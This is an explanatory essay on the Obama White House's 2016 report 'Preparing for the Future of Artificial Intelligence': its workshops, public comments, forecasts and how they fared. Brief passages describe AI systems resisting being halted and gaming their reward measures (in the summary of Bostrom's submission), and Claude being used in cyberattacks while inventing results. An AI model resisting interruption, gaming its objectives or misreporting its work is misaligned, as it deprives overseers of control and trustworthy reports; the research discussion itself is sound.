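# "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence": the Obama White House report of October 2016

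## How the report was made and what it contains

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* is a US government report on the state of artificial intelligence (AI), where the field was heading and what federal agencies should do about it. The White House released it on 12 October 2016, in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, led the work.

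The report's 23 recommendations were advice and did not have the force of law. They were addressed to government agencies, industry, educators and the research community, as Wright and Hager (2016) pointed out in *White House OSTP Report* on publication day. The report used "should" in its recommendations to agencies and "are encouraged to" in those to private institutions. It gave no agency new money or powers, so its effect depended on officials in that administration and the next choosing to act on it.

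John Holdren, Obama's science adviser and the director of OSTP, signed the covering letter with Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer. The NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence drafted the report. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, Smith's deputy, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Smith, was its executive secretary. The subcommittee included representatives from twenty departments and agencies, among them the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices within the Executive Office of the President. Its parent body, the NSTC's Committee on Technology, reviewed the report and concurred with it.

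### Workshops and written comments

The process took a little over five months. In a White House blog post of 3 May 2016, Felten announced the new subcommittee and a series of public workshops. The post was titled *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and the report later took the same title. Felten wrote that AI systems could "behave in surprising ways" and that people were relying on them more and more for advice. *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016), a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, listed four workshops. A fifth, in Palo Alto, joined the programme later.

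| Date (2016) | Place | Theme | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefit to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
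| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The discussions influenced the report. For example, speakers at several workshops brought up an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, apparently with a racial bias. The report's discussion of fairness opens with that case.

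OSTP also invited written comments. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Science and Technology Policy, 2016) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, on 27 June, with a deadline of 22 July. It covered eleven topics, including legal questions, safety and control, the economy, research gaps and the training of scientists. On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016) announced in *Public input and next steps future artificial intelligence* that individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry had sent 161 responses, and released them all.

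The number of responses is slightly inflated. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's compilation, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), includes the same text from the Google offshoot X twice, a student's comment twice, and three short entries in a row from one person. The responses also varied in quality. One commenter advised the government to use "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Asimov's. A truck driver warned that AI research would automate one of the most common jobs in the country. Others sent long technical submissions with bibliographies.

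### How the commenters divided over superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human intelligence, drew some of the sharpest disagreement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book on the subject had brought it to a wide public, wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Human-level AI might be possible within decades, Bostrom argued, and without research on safety and control it might become hard to make such systems behave as their designers intended. The submission asked the government to fund four lines of work that it called "shovel ready":

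- Scalable oversight: getting a learning system to behave as intended when human feedback becomes sparse or stops.
- Interruptibility: removing any incentive for a system to resist when people try to halt it.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from scoring well on its measure without doing what its designers wanted.
- Value learning: working out what people want without asking them directly, even though people are not perfectly rational.

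Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, also asked for research. His concern was that machines might pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals did not match what people wanted, not that they would wake up and rebel as in Hollywood films. To explain how this could happen, he quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. If a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the other variables to extreme values, since doing so does not lower its score and may raise it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the outcome can be terrible even though the system has done exactly what its builders specified.

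The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's professional body, told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom presented it. The association had over 3,000 members and described itself as the largest AI society in the world. It believed that successes on narrow problems such as the board game Go had misled the public into thinking that machines already had general, transferable intelligence.

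Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, went further and wrote that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. This is a weak reply, because Soares had disclaimed that idea and Russell's argument about neglected variables applies equally to machines that aren't sentient.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", but he also made a better argument. He said that nobody could quantify the risk, and that officials who spoke as though it were known would invite regulation with no grounding in costs and benefits. He therefore thought government should step in only when the prospect of harm became realistic. Whether that is good advice depends on how much warning one expects to get, which Hagemann did not discuss.

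These respondents were closer on what the government should do than their tone suggests. The AAAI called safety research urgent and wanted a funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It even asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up with them. The Chamber of Commerce supported federal research into safety and bias. Bostrom, on the other side, called regulation based on the long-term concerns "extremely premature and undesirable". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of the responses published after the report came out, includes the institute's own recommendation against "broad regulatory interventions".

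The National Science and Technology Council had good grounds for reporting a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. Commenters mostly thought the goals and structure of existing regulation were sufficient, and wanted agencies to adapt existing rules, such as those on vehicle safety. Many of them were companies and trade groups with an obvious interest in this approach, but the people most worried about AI took the same view.

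Not everyone shared the consensus against broad regulation, and the council did not report how many did. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted a legal duty to disclose the purpose and methods of all advanced AI systems, and research on detecting hidden systems by their use of energy, chips and network capacity. The AAAI opposed "discipline-wide blanket laws" but wanted model laws on who is to blame when an AI system makes a bad decision. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The report followed the majority, and Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) called the absence of any push for broad regulation the most important point for researchers.

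### Narrow AI, general AI and the machines of 2016

Much of the report's reasoning depends on a distinction between narrow and general AI. Narrow AI, in the National Science and Technology Council's words, "addresses specific application areas" such as strategic games, language translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a "notional future AI system" that shows apparently intelligent behaviour "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks".

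The report treats narrow and general AI as different in kind as well as in degree. According to a footnote, nobody had managed to extend one narrow solution into generally useful intelligent behaviour because narrow AI is a set of separate problems, each needing some methods of its own. The subcommittee saw "a broad chasm" between the two and placed general AI at least decades away.

DeepMind's submission illustrates what "narrow" meant. Its program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol earlier that year, a feat many had regarded as a grand challenge for the field, but it could only play Go. The company hoped to apply its techniques to problems such as climate modelling, but expected that AI would need several decades to understand the social and cultural context that human judgement draws on.

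The technology was improving faster on narrow tasks than experts had expected. The subcommittee dated the current wave of progress to about 2010 and gave three causes that reinforced one another: large collections of data, better learning algorithms that could use them, and computers powerful enough to run those algorithms. Its main example was ImageNet, a yearly contest in which programs classify photographs. The best program's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people on the same measure. These results cover only one task on one set of pictures.

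Most of this progress came from machine learning, which the report explains for newcomers. In an older approach, the expert system, programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into code. In machine learning, a practitioner starts with past examples, such as login attempts labeled as fraudulent or not, and sets some aside for testing. The practitioner then chooses a model, a mathematical structure with adjustable parameters, which the report compares to knobs on the front of a box. Training adjusts the parameters until the model does as well as possible on an objective function, a formula that typically rewards a close match to the examples and simpler rules. The practitioner then uses the examples set aside to test whether the model works on new cases. Deep learning, the branch that produced the most impressive results, passes the data through many layers of simple units, sometimes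 more than 100, so that one layer detects simple patterns in an image and the next detects patterns of those patterns.

The subcommittee acknowledged weaknesses in trained models. Researchers could construct images that looked like random noise to a person but that a model would label, with high confidence, as a particular object. A model's success was also hard to explain. Human decisions are opaque because people often cannot say why a choice felt right, whereas every number in a trained model is available but there may be hundreds of millions of them.

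One study of lymph node images helps to explain why the report favours pairing people with machines. In detecting cancer, an AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent and a human pathologist had an error rate of 3.5 percent. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.5 percent.

### The chapters and the companion documents

After this survey, the report has chapters on uses of AI for the public good and on AI in the federal government. The chapter on government discusses at length how much agencies differed in their ability to use AI. The National Institutes of Health had more than $30 billion a year for research and development, while the Department of Labor had $14 million. The chapter on regulation uses self-driving cars and drones as its main examples. A long chapter on research and the workforce covers federal funding, the lack of diversity among AI practitioners, and ways of monitoring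 progress. Another treats fairness and safety as related technical problems, since in both cases engineers must prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that they have done so. The last subject chapter covers international cooperation, cybersecurity and weapons.

The chapter on jobs and the economy is one page long. Its main worry is that automation could eliminate some low- and medium-skill jobs or push down their wages, and it leaves the analysis to a separate White House study.

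Two companion documents covered what the report left out. One of them, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, came out alongside it. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme, which coordinates federal computing research, wrote the plan after the subcommittee directed it to do so on 15 June 2016. The plan has seven strategies for federally funded research and ends with two recommendations: to develop a framework for coordinating federal investment in AI research, and to study how the country could sustain a workforce of AI researchers. Like the main report, the plan was not binding. Federal News Network explained that it set objectives agencies could pursue as their missions and budgets allowed, but did not set agendas for them.

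The second companion, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed in December 2016. It aimed to investigate the effects of automation on the US labour market and propose policy responses. Its tone was more urgent than the October report's. The White House wrote that AI would make the country richer, but that "aggressive policy action" would be necessary to help the Americans who lost out.

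## What the report expected of narrow AI, and what happened

In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines would "reach and exceed human performance on more and more tasks". They were right, but they named no tasks or dates, so only a halt in progress could have proved them wrong. The forecasts for vehicles, jobs, human-machine teams and cybersecurity are more specific and make better tests.

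### Cars and drones

The National Science and Technology Council reported a consensus among experts that automated cars would eventually be safer than human drivers, and might someday prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on US roads each year. It expected this to be difficult. US traffic kills about one person for every 100 million miles driven, so an automated car must handle a great many rare situations correctly to be as safe. Some of them require breaking the usual rules, such as crossing a double yellow line to avoid an accident. A system that learns from examples is most reliable on cases like those in its training data, which includes few of these rare situations.

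The best evidence comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. On 24 September 2026, Waymo (2026) released figures through the end of June, covering 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
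|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The top row works out at about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

To make the comparison fair, Waymo took the human figures from police records in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For the bottom row it also adjusted for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. The fact that driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt can't explain much of the gap, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by just as much. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96 percent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 percent.

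These are the company's figures about its own product, so an outside check matters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, provides one. It draws on the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety regulator and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

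The study included only 64 driverless Waymo crashes, and the results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. The good results therefore apply to Waymo and may not hold for other automated cars.

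Deaths are much harder to judge, because human drivers would be expected to have only two or three in 271 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that demonstrating reliability on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

The lower end of that range is easy to derive. If deaths occur at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*). For 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *r*, that chance must be at most 5 percent, which requires driving about 3/*r* miles without a death. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this is the 275 million miles that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes from the RAND study.

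Waymo's total is just short of that distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. Waymo's comparison ignores fault, so it has to count the crash even though its car was standing still. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate also includes freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

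California later ordered Waymo off its freeways over an "imminent hazard" after the cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A day later, on 18 November, Weaver's *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (2026) reported that the company had suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere. Construction zones, with their temporary and irregular layouts, are a good example of the unusual cases that worried the council.

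The safety forecast has come true for injuries on city streets, at least for Waymo, but whether it holds for deaths is not yet known. The larger hope of preventing most road deaths is still remote, because Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times Waymo's total to date.

The National Science and Technology Council cited a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimate that commercial drone registrations would exceed 600,000 by August 2017. The FAA's *Aerospace Forecast*, published in 2018, put the commercial fleet at about 110,000 at the end of 2017, less than a fifth of the estimate. FAA rules that took effect in August 2016 may have held down demand by limiting small commercial drones to daylight flights within the operator's sight and away from people, but the agency could have accounted for those rules in its estimate.

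### Jobs

The October report left the economics to a follow-up, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). The follow-up's central forecast was that AI would put the most pressure on low-paid workers.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) expected AI to continue a recent trend over the following decade. In the late twentieth century, computers replaced routine work such as filing and switchboard operation and made educated workers more productive, a pattern economists call skill-biased technical change. Nineteenth-century machines had often had the opposite effect, helping less skilled workers at the expense of artisans, whose crafts gave way to assembly lines.

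The CEA based its estimates on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford. They had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could take over within a decade or two, and concluded that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. The CEA sorted the occupations by hourly wage and found that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more.

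The report is inconsistent about what these percentages measure. The text and the chart's title treat them as shares of jobs, but the chart's axis is labelled "Median Probability of Automation". If the axis is right, 83 percent is the estimated chance of automation for a typical low-paid job, not a share of jobs. The ranking of the wage groups is the same either way.

Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argued that Frey and Osborne's total was far too high because machines take over individual tasks, and most jobs include some tasks that machines can't do. They estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were at risk of disappearing completely. But they agreed that less educated workers were most at risk. They estimated that 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

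The CEA made its own estimate of how many driving jobs automated vehicles might replace or greatly change. It covered six groups of drivers, with 3.7 million jobs in all. The estimated share was 80 to 100 percent for long-distance and other heavy truck drivers, but 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers, because someone still has to look after the children. The total was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, not counting any new ones, and the CEA warned that the change might take decades. That caution looks wise so far, since the number of heavy truck drivers, the largest group, rose from about 1.7 million in 2015 to about 2 million in 2023.

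The wage forecast has done worse, because the technology went in a direction the CEA did not expect. The Executive Office of the President wrote that AI could not yet replicate creativity, social intelligence or human judgement, and expected jobs requiring these skills to do well. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, turned out to be good at writing, translating, summarising and programming. People with degrees do a lot of this work. The December report did mention in a box on "The End of Work?" that AI was getting better at translation and basic writing, but this did not affect the figures.

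Later studies of exposure accordingly reversed the ranking. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated tasks by whether a language model could cut the time they take by at least half without reducing quality, and found that higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed. Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee behind the October report, wrote *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023) with Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, which found that highly paid white-collar occupations may be the most exposed.

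Exposure is not the same as job loss, since a worker who gets more done may become more valuable. The employment studies of 2026 are mixed:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.
- The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount.
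- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which points to some other cause.

None of these studies sorts workers by wage, so they do not test the CEA's forecast directly. If AI caused the American and French results, it is affecting beginners in exposed occupations, many of which pay well later in a career. The CEA had a different group in mind, low-paid workers with less education. I think the wage forecast was wrong about language models, but it may still prove right about robots and vehicles.

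The December report's broader analysis depends less on that ranking. It recommended investing in AI, educating and training people for new kinds of work, and strengthening support for those who lose their jobs. It based the last recommendation on evidence that workers displaced in earlier layoffs still earned at least 10 percent less than before ten years later. That is a reason to help people who lose good office jobs as well as those who lose poorly paid ones. The report also considered that the gains from AI might go to a very small group, even smaller than the highly skilled.

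### Human-machine teams

Both reports presented people and machines working together as promising. The CEA expected demand for labour to grow most where people complement AI, so a good deal of its optimism about jobs depends on such teams doing better than machines alone.

The October report's main evidence was the lymph node study, in which adding the AI's judgement to the pathologist's cut the error rate from 3.5 to 0.5 percent. The National Science and Technology Council described this as an 85 percent reduction.

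In the original study, *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016), Wang, Khosla and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. The AI had an AUC of 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995. Subtracting each from one gives the council's error rates, to within a tenth of a percentage point. But an AUC of 0.925 does not mean that the AI misdiagnosed 7.5 percent of the slides, because the number of wrong diagnoses depends on how high a score has to be before a slide is classified as cancerous.

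The study also involved only one pathologist, who reviewed the slides independently. The researchers combined the pathologist's judgements with the machine's mathematically. The result shows that the person and the machine made different mistakes, but not what happens when a doctor sees the machine's answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

The slides came from a public contest that continued until late 2016. Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2017) published the contest's results in *Diagnostic Assessment of Deep Learning Algorithms for Detection of Lymph Node Metastases in Women With Breast Cancer*. The best algorithm reached an AUC of 0.994 without a pathologist, practically the same as a pathologist and an algorithm had scored together a few months earlier.

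The council's other example was chess. It wrote that a weaker computer with a human teammate can often beat a stronger computer. It cited a 2010 essay by the former world champion Garry Kasparov, who described a 2005 tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in managing their machines. Chess programs have improved enormously since then, and a human partner now adds very little.

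Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the general claim by pooling 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI tended to help when the person was better alone, but when the AI was better alone, adding a person tended to make the results worse. A likely reason is that people often can't tell when to overrule the AI, so they reject some good advice and accept some bad. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions.

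The council was therefore right that AI can improve human work, and its pathology example fits the pattern, since the pathologist was the stronger partner. But it wrongly treated the team's advantage as lasting. As AI gets better at a task, the reasons for keeping a person involved have to be more about accountability or safety than accuracy.

### Cybersecurity

The National Science and Technology Council expected AI to play a growing role in both defending and attacking computer systems. Making software secure took a lot of experts' time, and automating some of their work might bring strong security to many more systems at much lower cost. As evidence, the council cited the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that ended on 4 August 2016, in which programs competed to find and repair software flaws without human help.

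It was an impressive demonstration in an artificial setting. The programs worked on software written for the contest, running on a stripped-down operating system. When the winner, Mayhem, later played against human teams at a hacking conference, it finished last.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, allows a fairly direct comparison. This time the organisers planted flaws in real open-source code, and the competitors combined language models with older methods of analysis. Their systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was roughly $150 per task, which is good support for the council's expectation about cost.

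AI systems can now search large codebases for unknown flaws, write tests to confirm them, and propose repairs. Defense still depends heavily on people, because someone has to review each repair and everyone who uses the software has to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that hasn't been fixed.

The council said almost nothing about this imbalance. It noted that AI would have offensive uses, but its discussion is nearly all about defence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI model, Claude, to attack about thirty organisations, with a few successes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although it sometimes invented results. The forecast of more automation by both attackers and defenders was correct, but the council should have given more attention to attackers.

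## General AI: the forecast, the milestones and the argument about policy

In the covering letter, Holdren and Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broadly applicable intelligence in the next 20 years. In the body of the report, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that general AI was at least decades away, and described this as the consensus of private-sector experts.

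### Why the council thought general AI was far off

The council's main reason was the "broad chasm" it saw between narrow and general AI, since each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods.

The council also pointed to the field's history of failed predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts about machine translation were also far too optimistic. A review of 95 predictions made from 1950 to 2012 found that most put the arrival of general AI within 20 years.

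This history is a good reason to distrust people who say that general AI is close, but it doesn't justify confidence that it is far away. One of the council's footnotes cites a large review of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding also applies to forecasts that something won't happen for 20 years. Another footnote gives the range of expert opinion as "2030 to centuries from now", which is hard to reconcile with a consensus on "at least decades".

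The council also cited a survey of AI researchers by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Half of the respondents thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of human-level general AI by 2040, then 24 years away. If the chance, *p*, is the same every year, then (1 − *p*)^24 = 0.5, and *p* is about 2.8 percent. Over the 20 years of the other forecast, the chance would be 1 − 0.5^(20/24), or about 44 percent.

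This figure would be lower if the yearly chance rose over time, because more of the probability would fall in the last four years. If the yearly chance rose steadily from zero, the total chance by 2036 would be about 38 percent, which few people would call "very unlikely".

There were reasons to discount the survey. Müller and Bostrom had asked about machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than doing the full range of cognitive tasks. Some of their respondents came from a conference on general AI, and people who attend such conferences are probably more optimistic than most. The council didn't make these points, but it called the predictions "highly uncertain", which is a reason to avoid confident forecasts in either direction.

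### Three signs that general AI might be near

At workshops and meetings in 2016, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. The council sorted the answers into three views, each with its own kind of milestone.

On one view, narrow systems would gradually broaden until a single system could handle many loosely defined tasks. The council's example was a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Language models have broadened in this way for work on a screen, where one system can write, translate, summarise and program. Cleaning a house is different because a robot has to deal with objects it has never seen, and its mistakes can cause physical damage.

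The cleaning robot is an odd test, though, because cleaning a house also takes manual dexterity. The council defined general AI by cognitive tasks, so a machine could meet the definition and still be unable to change a bed.

Another view was that AI's separate methods would merge, and that the milestone would be a single method that could do what had previously required several. This has happened with the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and first tested mainly on translation. Developers now use it for text, images, sound and robot control.

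Game-playing programs changed in a similar way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AlphaZero, the successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaZero can learn several games by playing against itself, given little more than a description of the game and enough computing power.

The last view was that progress would come from solving particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on one task to learn or perform another. The council imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

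A first version of this appeared in November 2016, a month after the report, in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* by Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google. They trained one network on several language pairs, with a marker at the start of each sentence indicating which language to translate into. A network trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, although its training data contained no examples of that pair. The translations were usable but worse than those produced in two steps through English.

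This was less than the council had imagined, because the network already knew both languages and only the pairing was new, but it went beyond the council's example by needing no further training. Today's language models learn many languages from one large body of text, and they can translate between them or write Russian poetry on request. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they have made it "relatively trivial" to build a translation application. AI has now reached the transfer-learning milestone, at least as the council illustrated it.

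The forecast rested mainly on the council's view that it was infeasible to generalise a narrow solution to a wide range of tasks, which turned out to be wrong. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a text, which looks like a very narrow task, and the resulting model is useful for a huge range of others.

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that this proves less than it seems to, because a general method does not by itself produce a working application. AlphaZero could learn by playing itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. On this view, much of the chasm that once lay in the methods now lies in making them reliable in the world. That is a good reason to expect slow adoption in dangerous or tightly regulated work, but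 a weaker reason to expect general AI to arrive slowly, because the council defined general AI by what a system can do.

### Where the forecast stands

The forecast's date is still ten years away, so nobody can tell yet whether it was right. Later forecasts are hard to compare with it because they depend so much on how general AI is defined. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity". Forecasters there put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 95 percent.

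The question defines parity by performance on exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. A system could pass every such exam and still be unable to do much of what people do at work. This milestone is therefore easier to reach than general AI as the council defined it. Someone could consistently expect parity by 2040 and general AI much later, so a forecast of parity by 2040 does not necessarily contradict the council.

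The council's forecast for 2036 may still prove right. But "very unlikely" was too confident even on the evidence the council cited, and it is harder to defend now that the barrier between narrow and general systems has turned out to be much lower than supposed.

### The argument that policy should be the same either way

The council did not rest its advice on the forecast alone. It also argued that the government could leave the question of superintelligence open:

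1. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
2. The best way to prepare for speculative long-term risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that already exist, while funding research on more capable systems and how to manage them.
3. Superintelligence therefore deserves some attention but should not be the main driver of AI policy.

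This argument is attractive because, if it works, officials can support the same programme whether they think the chance of superintelligence is 1 percent or 50 percent.

But they might not want the same amount of it. Both could favour research on controlling advanced AI, but one might want to spend ten million dollars and the other ten billion. The argument shows, at most, that the two officials would list the same policies, not that the fears should have little effect on budgets or on what the government does first.

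In 2016, even MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about superintelligence, called the report "very promising" and drew attention to its advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This was consistent with MIRI's own submission, which had asked for research and opposed broad regulation.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was pleased for nearly the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the report "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity, by which he meant machines surpassing human intelligence and replacing people as the dominant species. He thought progress towards general AI had been disappointing and saw no sign of improvement in the foreseeable future. "Ignores" is too strong, since the council discussed the concerns and recommended research on them.

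Bundy criticised the council for saying nothing about how to explain narrow AI to the public. Every intelligent creature before AI was a generalist, so people naturally assume that a machine that is brilliant at Go could at least cope with driving a car.

The report says that many people have compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, who had already asked for compulsory disclosure in his response to the government's call for comments, thought the right comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain (*White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, 2016). He reasoned that minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce brains better than ours. This reasoning supports the possibility of superintelligence but gives little indication of when it would arrive.

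Hibbard's policy proposals weaken the council's case more. Besides disclosure, he wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, much as it does with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Monitoring on that scale would be hard to justify for software that recommends films or reads medical scans. It makes sense if AI might become as dangerous as those weapons, so this policy does depend on whether the fears are justified.

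### How much warning there would be

President Obama gave a more relaxed version of the council's view in an interview with *WIRED* magazine, which MIRI quoted at length. He said that general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. He saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would indicate it was approaching. He expected that if it took three or five decades to arrive, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

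Waiting is reasonable if the warning comes early enough. Waiting would be much riskier if AI systems could design better AI systems, which could design better ones still, and progress suddenly sped up. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

Felten, the subcommittee's co-chair, explained his doubts about the singularity in January 2018 in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He wrote that a literal singularity would require the growth rate of machine intelligence to become infinite, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting this. He added that almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

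Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. Economic output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but over a longer period its growth rate has increased. Population growth, for example, rose from about 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Christiano accepted that growth must slow eventually, but asked whether it might first reach 10 or 100 percent a year.

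In his second Princeton CITP post, Felten made a better argument, based on chess. For more than 30 years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, rose only linearly. If designing AI is like chess, each gain in intelligence will speed up further progress less than the one before. Felten supposed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, d*I*/d*t* = *k* log *I*. Intelligence at time *T* then grows like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly.

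The conclusion depends heavily on that logarithm. If the rate of improvement is proportional to intelligence itself, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to any power of intelligence greater than one, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. The chess evidence also depends on the choice of scale, because each equal step in Elo multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. A 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64 percent, and an 800-point lead gives 99 percent. Felten acknowledged that nobody could know whether designing machines resembles chess, and put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

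Even if he was right, superintelligence could still arrive slowly. The council noted in a footnote that machine intelligence might continue to increase gradually after surpassing human intelligence. Governments would then have more time to prepare, but they would still need policies for machines more capable than people.

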